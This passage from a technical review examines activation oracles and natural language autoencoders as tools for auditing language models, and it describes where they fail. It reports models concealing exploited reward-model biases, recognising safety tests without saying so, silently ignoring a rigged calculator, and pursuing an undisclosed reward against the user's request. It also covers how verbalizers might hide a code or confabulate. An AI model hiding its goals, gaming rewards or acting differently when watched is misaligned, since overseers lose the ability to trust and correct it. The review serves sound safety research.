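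Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained their own oracles for Claude Opus 4.6, point out that a question gives an oracle a cue to build a plausible story around. When a prompt concerned bypassing electronic locks, an oracle produced a confident explanation that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with the prompt. They also found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. One such change replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether it had answered out of ethical concern. They caution that training on a single narrow dataset probably made both problems worse.

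### Oracles that ignore what they have always seen

Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on the model under suspicion can make it worse at revealing what that model hides. They tested oracles on helpful Taboo models trained purely on the game. Oracles trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for those trained on a Taboo model with a different word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word.

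The failure is specific to the word hidden by the model the oracle was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. The failing oracles were often confident in a wrong answer, so a user could not have relied on low confidence to detect the failure.

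The information does reach the oracle. When the target had given a hint, a probe on one of the oracle's last layers identified the secret word about 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five words. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probe was trained on other examples from the same fine-tuned models and may have learned to recognize each model rather than its word. A better test undid the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 only. This made the word more probable again, so the problem is at least partly in how the oracle turns what it receives into an answer.

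Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same pattern with two other quirks, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on military submarines. They built oracles from small models that already had one of the quirks. An oracle built from the Italian food model rarely detected that preference, even in models that had acquired it through a different kind of training. But it detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle built from a normal model did.

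They suggest a simple reason. Write the target's activation on a prompt x as

a(x) = μ + q + δ(x)

where μ is the model's average activation, q is the part that comes from the quirk, and δ(x) depends on the prompt. The training questions ask about the prompt, so only δ(x) helps the oracle answer them. An oracle trained on the normal model learns to ignore μ, and q stands out when it later reads a quirky model. An oracle trained on the quirky model sees q in every example and learns to ignore that too. The quirk needn't be perfectly constant, as long as no training answer ever depends on it.

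Alternatively, an oracle may inherit secrecy from the model it copies. That may partly explain the Taboo result, but not the result for a taste for Italian food, which isn't a secret. Bersia and Gaintseva also say that their oracles differed only in which model supplied the training activations, which favors learned ignoring.

This limits what the earlier successes show, because Karvonen and colleagues always trained the oracle on the original model and then used it to read a fine-tuned copy, so they always had a clean version. If a tendency emerges gradually during a model's main training, there may be no clean version from before it appeared. Fornasiere and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the quirk was fully present from the start. It is still unknown how well an oracle trained on an early version of a model would work on a later one.

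### Repairs and AObench

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the training questions. Many of LatentQA's questions concern details of a prompt that may be hard to recover from the activations, and an oracle that must answer them anyway learns to guess or be vague. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

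They also replaced the web text used for predicting nearby tokens with on-policy data, which is text the target itself wrote. Predicting how a web page continues mostly requires knowing its earlier text, while predicting what the target will write next may require reading what it is about to do. Finally, they gave the oracle activations from five neighboring layers instead of one and doubled the insertion strength.

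To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of eleven tests for oracles. Several have known answers, such as Taboo words. Others check whether the oracle invents details, or whether its answers change when the same tokens come from different contexts. The scores below are adjusted so that chance is 0:

| Training | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original oracle | 0.244 |
| On-policy text only | 0.274 |
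| New questions only | 0.310 |
| All changes | 0.435 |

The score on a combined measure of avoiding false claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative gain, but remained low. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial.

They also argue that some earlier failures came from the scoring. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 30% for every flattering response and 10% for every honest one. It would always answer "No" and get half of a balanced test right, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. On a test for flattery, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83, where AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Scoring cannot be the whole explanation,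 because the swimming-pool researchers also used AUC in their test for flattery and found only 0.60, though with a larger model and different examples.

Users can reduce made-up answers without retraining by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight responses agree. On Taboo, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3% among the answers kept, but only 19.4% of cases passed. The rule therefore kept correct answers for about 18% of all cases and discarded about 60% of the answers that had been right. It also does not catch errors that the oracle repeats, like the "10" and "12" in the arithmetic test.

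When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for specific tasks, the oracles could usually match a linear probe but never clearly exceeded it. In a single run, a model trained on the preceding text instead of the activations performed about as well as the oracle, although the researchers don't consider this strong evidence. An oracle's main advantage over a probe is that it can take questions for which nobody has collected labeled examples, but its answers to those questions are also the hardest to check.

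## Natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, so their training covers only properties that researchers can set up or look up in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need known answers. Its verbalizer describes an activation in prose, its reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and both models learn from the difference between the original and the reconstruction. The verbalizer also receives no question, so it can't make up a story based on one, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw oracles do.

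### The round trip

In one example, the target model processes a text about a purge at the Korean court in 1519 that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", and produces an activation h at the last token. For the Claude NLAs, h usually comes from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers scale h to a length of 1, which discards its strength. The scaling in Karvonen and colleagues' oracles also does this.

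The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. Its fixed prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text. The activation h, multiplied by a large constant, replaces the embedding of one special token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. It samples each token from its predicted probabilities, so the same activation gives a somewhat different text each time.

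The reconstructor never sees h. It is a second copy of the target, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z, and a learned affine map turns its own activation at the last token into a guess, R(z). The loss is the average squared distance between the guess and the original:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. Suppose a model has two equally common activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the texts let the reconstructor produce (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.2, 0.8) for the second, the squared error is 0.08 and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. If the verbalizer writes the same text for both, the reconstructor can do no better than output the mean, which gives an FVE of 0. An explanation therefore raises the FVE by distinguishing one activation from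 another. The text can omit anything that is the same in every activation, because the reconstructor can learn it as a constant.

### Training two models at once

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, with z as the input and h as the target. The verbalizer is harder to train because it outputs words, and the error can't flow back through a word to show how to improve it slightly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning. In their open-model version, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor's error on each one determines its reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. If four explanations lead to errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the first two become more likely because their errors are below the average of 0.45, and the last two become less likely.

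This procedure fails if the verbalizer starts as a plain copy of the target. The copy writes nonsense because it was never trained on inputs where a middle-layer activation replaces a word. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

The remedy is a warm start, a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes many snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to write each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount. Raising the FVE of Google's Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

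The reward also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from its warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the penalty as the KL divergence between the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities and those it had after the warm start. The penalty discourages descriptions that the reconstructor can use but a person can't understand.

### Where the designers' guesses enter

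Opus 4.5 saw only the snippets, not the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instructed it to give the four or five features most important for predicting the next words, focusing on what a language model "must be thinking about" where the text ends. They admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". For the Korean text, Opus wrote that "Jos" had to be completed as "Joseon", that the style was formal and chronicle-like, and that quoted exchanges about a minister's fate would probably follow.

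Those guesses are reasonable, but they shape what the verbalizer writes later. The designers decided that an activation should read as a ranked list of features that help predict text, with the last item about the last token, and they used Opus to guess what those features were likely to be. The verbalizer keeps Opus's format of short paragraphs with topic headings throughout reinforcement learning. If a model's state held something of little use for predicting the next words, such as a goal it wasn't yet acting on, the warm start would offer few examples of how to describe it.

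Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the summaries introduce unknown biases into the text. They mostly used web-like documents rather than chats to keep Opus from speculating about an assistant's motives, but they did not study the effect carefully. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* has since tested whether a good reconstruction is evidence that the text is accurate, by training an NLA on deliberately false summaries.

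### Looking for a private code

Two language models that train together could develop a code, in which word order or an odd choice of synonym carries information that the reconstructor uses but a human reader would miss. To look for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations without changing their meaning, passed the new versions to the reconstructor and measured the FVE again. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. The drop did not grow as training went on, so little information is hidden in the wording.

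Two other rewrites did lower the FVE substantially. One condensed the explanation to two or three sentences, which removes information. The other made it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected these losses and don't regard them as clear evidence of a code. But the second loss suggests that some of the claims a sensible reader would reject are useful to the reconstructor. For example, "a horse" and "a donkey" can't both be right, but together they might point toward the activation for a mule.

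The paraphrase test also can't detect a code hidden in an explanation's content. If the verbalizer always named a particular wrong king when a text had some unrelated property, the explanation would still name that king after being shuffled or translated into French.

The other way a verbalizer can cheat is by copying, since repeating the input word for word would give the reconstructor all it needs. NLA explanations do sometimes quote their context, but they can't reproduce all of it because the training contexts are longer than the explanations. Copying a short passage can still help the reconstructor a lot. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for the small open model Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of each text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They also built a verbalizer that received activations from 12 positions.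 Its explanations shared runs of 11.2 consecutive tokens with the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version.

### Which claims to believe

Many claims in an explanation concern the text that the target model was reading, so one can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations for Opus 4.6 into separate claims and compare each with the source. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* lists the results:

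| Kind of claim | Example for the Korean text | Share that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | it concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | it mentions a figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | it contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Themes probably do better partly because they are easier to get right, since a theme like "historical records" fits many more texts than an exact quotation does. Most of the false claims were related to the context. For example, one explanation named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source on the period that does not appear in the text.

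The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, while the reconstructions kept improving. The explanations also did better on five tests where researchers knew what the activation should contain, though some of these gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A model that only read the input would do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing stages of training but don't show that the NLA reveals anything beyond the input text.

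A user can look for repetition to sort good claims from bad. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which also appeared at earlier positions were more likely to be true. How far this helps depends on the starting odds. Suppose true details recur 60% of the time and false ones 30%. Among recurring details, the share of true ones would be

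0.24 × 0.6 / (0.24 × 0.6 + 0.76 × 0.3) = 39%

so a repeated detail would still be false more often than not. Neighboring positions also have similar activations, and the same verbalizer reads them all, so ten agreeing explanations are much weaker evidence than ten independent witnesses.

The reconstructor provides another way to check an explanation's claims. On average, deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. But within a single explanation, the pattern is too noisy to settle whether a given claim is true.

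All of this concerns claims about the input. Auditors most want to read claims about the model itself, such as that Opus 4.6 "suspects" something, but nobody can look those up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for themes, treat them as a source of hypotheses, and then test the hypotheses by other means.

### From Russian replies to faulty training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian, Korean, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who wrote in English about suicide and mentioned vodka. The NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and described the user as really a native Russian speaker. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

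The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. Long before the switch, the explanations persistently mentioned the language that the model was about to use, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbalizer that tended to mention foreign languages in general would not produce this pattern.

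The model fixated on the user's "real" language even though the prompt hardly hinted at one. The researchers guessed that it had trained on some malformed examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on these pairs would learn to look for faint traces of the original language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

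This is the most convincing use of NLAs so far, because the evidence that confirmed the guess came from a dataset and did not depend on the verbalizer. Many individual sentences in the explanations may still have been false, but the theme was right and led people to the evidence.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer. The researchers checked this with a different tool, an attribution graph, in which features for "ends in 91" outweighed those for "ends in 92". The explanations referred to deception only at the answer token, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took to mean that the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. Someone who read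 only that token's explanation might have drawn a more alarming conclusion.

### Editing an explanation to change a rhyme

The reconstructor can also turn an edited explanation into a change in the model. In the couplet about the carrot, swapping the rabbit for a mouse in the explanation changed the rhyme in roughly half of the trials. With Δ = R(z_mouse) − R(z_rabbit), the researchers changed the activation at the line break after "grab it" to

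h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other has an advantage over inserting R(z_mouse) directly. At an FVE of around 0.6, a reconstruction misses a good part of the activation, and inserting it would delete that part from the model. Subtracting cancels any errors the two reconstructions share.

With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared as the rhyme. An α of 0.5 is a large change, since the added vector is half as long as the activation, and it damaged some of the lines, including one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the mouse reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. On the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement reliably produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme plan, so the choice of layer may explain some of the failures.

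The experiment supports the explanation's main idea but little else in it. The explanation also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Since the edited text contains the word "mouse", the added vector might just make the model more likely to write "mouse" in any context.

A second experiment addresses that objection. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference vector at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. Because the edit didn't specify an answer,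 the vector seems to have acted on what the model represented about the reward. However, the original behavior depends on details such as the size of the reward, and it apparently doesn't occur through Claude's public interface.

### Measuring unspoken test awareness

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also recognize one without mentioning it. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. It declined to do so, and in one run its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanations of its internal states included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

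Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn such sentences into a rate by picking 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, excluding tool calls. The verbalizer generates an explanation for each token. A second language model, the grader, classifies each explanation as either referring to a test or merely describing the task. If the grader flags any of the 50 explanations as referring to a test, the transcript counts as test-aware.

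Each step can add errors. Two of the researchers labeled 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. The any-of-50 rule magnifies small error rates. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary explanations at random, it would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of ordinary transcripts. But it flagged only two of 50 transcripts (4%) from the company's own use of Claude Code, its coding tool, which implies a rate of about one explanation in 1,200. The disagreements must therefore have been mostly cases the grader missed, or concentrated in explanations that were hard to judge.

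Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The explanations had presumably picked up that topic, and the grader mistook it for a belief that the model was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% as an approximate noise floor and look for evaluations above 5%. Ten of the 16 were, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

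With two flags out of 50, the true floor could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% or 7% on an evaluation doesn't by itself show that the rate is above the floor. The rate for SWE-bench Verified is clearly above that range, and the low rate on Claude.ai suggests that the floor is near the lower end, at least for ordinary chat.

The blackmail test is the exception, because its NLA measure was lower than the count of open statements. It was also the only evaluation in which the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. Sampling explains some of the shortfall. If the suspicion occupies 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will include any of them only 22% of the time. But sampling more tokens wouldn't fix all of it, because the explanations for tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion didn't mention the suspicion either.

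No one can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed things that should affect the belief and checked whether the measure changed too. Besides comparing tests with real use, they computed a vector from prompts that do or don't announce a test and added it to the model's activations. Pushing toward test awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing away lowered it, including on two exam-style benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a request from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

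These results show that the measure responds in the right direction, but they don't fully separate "the model believes this is a test" from "this text looks like a test". The added vector carries the concept of testing, which a verbalizer could report whether or not the model believed it was being tested. A realistic rewrite changes the text, so a verbalizer that recovered the text and used its own training to recognize exam questions would also mention tests less often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conjecture that a verbalizer given only one activation has little room for such inferences.

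They caution that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary. The measure is meant for comparing one evaluation or condition with another.

The figures for newer models come from a different procedure and can't be compared with the 16% or 26% for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript of Claude Mythos 5.2 and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the sense of being tested to a concrete choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored that high, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. cheema's main complaint is that the published results don't show how test awareness changes the model's behavior.

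### Searching for a hidden motive

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a secret flaw and another has to find it. The flawed model here was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. The auditor, an AI agent, won if it found the common cause of the odd behavior.

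With an NLA, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, according to Anthropic. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and found NLA explanations that referred to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

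The NLA gave the auditor a limited advantage. The auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, and the NLA didn't help it find significantly more individual quirks. Explanations from an NLA at a later layer never mentioned reward models, although they did mention specific biases. When the auditor could search the documents used in the first stage of training, a simple search worked well and the NLA added nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also extended an earlier study's grading rules to credit evidence from model internals. That seems fair, but it favors a tool that supplies such evidence.

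The result is more interesting because both halves of the NLA started as copies of the flawed model, and oracles trained on the model under suspicion had failed. Relevant mentions appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, so the idea was not constant across positions. A flaw that shifted every activation by the same amount would be easier to miss, since describing it would not improve the reconstruction.

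### Newer versions

NLAs have since become a regular part of pre-release audits. Bazzani and Mossing mention training runs of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor its output. In one of their tests designed to resemble auditing more closely, Qwen3-8B had to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book, either from the text or from NLA explanations of a few activations. Across 32 wordings of the question, it nearly always did better with the explanations. Qwen's activations therefore seem to hold knowledge about authors that the model doesn't report when asked. But some of the improvement could come from the verbalizer, which had learned how to characterize a text from summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

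Scores on every test improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. With further training, the explanations became less likely to reveal a book's period or a plausible method for a math problem, even as the reconstructions improved. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that such information helps the reconstruction little, so training replaces it with content that helps more.

The researchers also tried to reduce false claims directly. For the last 50 rounds, a judge compared each explanation with the source text and several continuations generated by the model, and rewarded specific, correct claims. Accuracy rose substantially, but the NLA became somewhat less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected. Using the same reward throughout training backfired. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA's explanation had mentioned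 UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The heavily supervised NLA's explanation described an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is true but nearly useless. In both cases, the judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the reward did not directly encourage those claims to be true.

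## Whether good reconstruction makes an explanation true

Nobody can look up what an activation means, so Anthropic counts an explanation as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. The reasoning is that the second model sees only the explanation, so if it produces nearly the right vector, the explanation must describe the activation. Several researchers tested this in 2026, mostly on small open models, and found that a model can rebuild an activation well from an explanation even when most of the explanation's claims are false.

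### What the round trip proves

A high FVE rules out text that comes entirely from the verbalizer's prior, because the reconstructor can't beat a constant guess unless the text carries information about the activation. But the words' ordinary meanings may not be what carries that information. Take the translator that reads a two-digit state in the wrong order and outputs "bus" for every dog. A reconstructor trained with it would learn to turn "bus" into the vector for a dog. The reconstruction would be perfect, but a person reading the text would think the network had been shown a bus.

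A text can also allow the right activation to be reconstructed without explaining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a hypothetical explanation that makes two claims: that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words in the first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If someone replaced the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

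The rabbit experiment doesn't seem to settle whether good reconstruction makes an explanation true, even though changing the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation changed the model's rhyme. According to the paper, the word "mouse" does lead the reconstructor to a different activation, but researchers learned what that activation does by adding it to the model and reading the output. A false description that led to the same activation would have scored just as well. This seems right, and it means that the evidence for the rhyme plan came from the intervention rather than from the FVE.

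### Starting from false summaries

Two researchers tested the argument directly by changing the summaries an NLA learns from during its warm start. They ran Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B with a fifth of the usual number of documents. A normal NLA trained this way reached an FVE of 0.70.

The researchers began with content that no activation could support. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the verbalizer learned to end every explanation with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 rounds, about an eighth of the training. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries, which should be harder to remove. After 100 rounds, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds, 0.6% did. By the end, only two in 1,000 contained the word, one of them in a reference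 to Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection for Carthage.

The NLA passed both tests, probably because explanations were limited to 150 tokens. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor, and a flowery metaphor takes up space that plainer words could use better. The tests show that training removes useless text, but a false claim can still help reconstruction if it changes with the activation.

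For the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. In its summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the NLA's claims about 1,000 new texts. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody can check whether it is true of the model's computation.

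| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims in the finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reconstructed almost as well as the normal NLA, although its claims were about a tenth as likely to be true. Reinforcement learning made its claims slightly more truthful but made the normal NLA's claims less truthful.

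The false summaries were still partly correct. The workshop text broke off at the word "wheat", and Claude's summary quoted that word correctly, as its summaries nearly always did. A correct last token may be enough for a decent reconstruction. Deleting the final paragraph of an explanation, which usually discusses the last token, ruins the reconstruction, while deleting both of the other paragraphs barely affects it. *some observations about nla explanations* suggests this is because the last token matters much more to the activation than the general theme does. The two researchers also trained an NLA on final paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

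*nla thought anchors* studied activations taken as a model approached an answer and found instead that the first sentence mattered most. Which part matters most may therefore depend on the NLA and the token. In both cases, a small part of the text accounts for much of the score, and we can learn little about the rest from the score.

The false claims may also help reconstruction if they follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages for texts about crafts and medieval battles for texts about politics, the reconstructor can learn what each invention stands for, as it could with the bus. The experiment doesn't show how much of the FVE comes from such patterns and how much from the last token.

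A quick follow-up replaced the summaries with the last 64 tokens of each text. The verbalizer was very bad at quoting them, and its first round trips had an FVE of only 0.19, which rose to 0.67 after reinforcement learning. For a text about paleo recipes, this NLA made up a passage about paleo cooking that ended in "macaron", the correct last token. Claude's analyses, Claude's falsehoods and imitations of the source all led to an FVE of about 0.7, so a reader can't use FVE to judge how much of an explanation to believe.

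### Informative text with unsupported claims

An explanation full of false claims can still be informative. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and accuracy separately. One AI judge answered questions about the source text after reading only the explanation. Another compared the explanation's claims with the source. They applied both judges to four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models:

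| Target model | Questions about the source answered correctly | Correct continuation chosen from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The judge could almost always tell how the text continued, yet more than three quarters of the claims were unsupported by the source. One source stated that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text gave a person's real name, but it listed three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

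These percentages leave out predictions of later text and claims about the model's hidden computation, because those can't be checked against the source. They therefore cover the claims that are easiest to check and don't directly measure the ones auditors care about most.

Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and followed them through training. An index of unsupported claims and writing defects, such as contradictions and repetition, rose with the FVE. The correlations were 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since any two quantities that rise during the same training run will correlate. But they do show that the text didn't become more accurate as reconstruction improved.

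The explanations became more informative over the same period. Lek and colleagues paired similar sources that differ in one answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge who lent the book. Guessing gives 50%, and their results work out to a typical probability for the right answer of 60% to 67% after the warm start and 68% to 82% late in training.

### What the average hides

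Lek and colleagues also found a flaw in the reward itself. Let h be an activation and u the reconstructor's guess, both with a length of 1. Then

‖h − u‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² − 2h·u = 2 − 2h·u

Several activations can lead to the same text z. If μ(z) is their average, the expected loss is 2 − 2μ(z)·u. This is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ(z), so the best possible loss is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

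The text therefore affects the verbalizer's reward only through the average of the activations that fit it. Adding information that leaves this average unchanged does not raise the reward, even with a perfect reconstructor.

Suppose a model has four equally common activations: east (1, 0), west (−1, 0), north (0, 1) and south (0, −1). With no text, their average is (0, 0) and the lowest possible loss is 2. The text "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, which is one bit of information, but the average is still (0, 0) and the loss is still 2. The text "east or north" also carries one bit, but its average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, so the loss falls to 0.59 and only this text earns a reward.

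This explains how training can neglect true information, but not why false claims would increase. Real activations will also rarely cancel as neatly as east and west do. Lek and colleagues treat the connection to confabulation as a question for experiments.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and trains it to work out the noise. The noisy copy is

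x = ah + bε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise. Say the true activation is east and the noisy copy, rescaled by 1/a, is (0.55, 0.5), with b/a = 0.6. East and north are about equally close to this point, so without any text the best estimate is a compromise, (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The text "east or west" rules out north. The best estimate becomes (0.91, 0), and the error falls to 0.01.

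Very little noise would give the answer away whatever the text, and pure noise would bring back the original flaw. The reward therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ average of ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise and λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio a²/b². In the four-direction example, "east or west" improves this reward by about ln 2, or one bit, so the reward now matches the amount of information the text gives a reader.

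Lek and colleagues compared the two rewards on three models:

| Target model | Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Questions answered correctly, ordinary NLA | Questions answered correctly, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

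Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on every model with little change in usefulness, but most of its claims were still unsupported. Its reward favors text that helps predict the activation, whether or not the text is true. Flow-NLA also differs from the ordinary recipe in more than its reward. For instance, it scores explanations with a running average of recent versions of the reconstructor, while the ordinary recipe uses the current version. Lek and colleagues warn against crediting the whole improvement to the new reward.

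### The right activation and the wrong claim

An auditor who reads that a user asked about trademarks wants to know whether the user did ask about trademarks or asked about copyright instead. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, calls this discrimination, which means telling a true account of an activation from a false account of it. Identification means telling which activation an account belongs to. NLA training compares each reconstruction with a single target and does not require the text to rule out a rival account, so Denamganaï predicted that NLAs would be good at identification and poor at discrimination.

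The test used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Instead of a human auditor, Denamganaï used the NLA's own reconstructor to turn each candidate account into a vector, then selected the account whose vector was closest to the real activation. This should favor the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the selection uses the real activation, which a human never sees.

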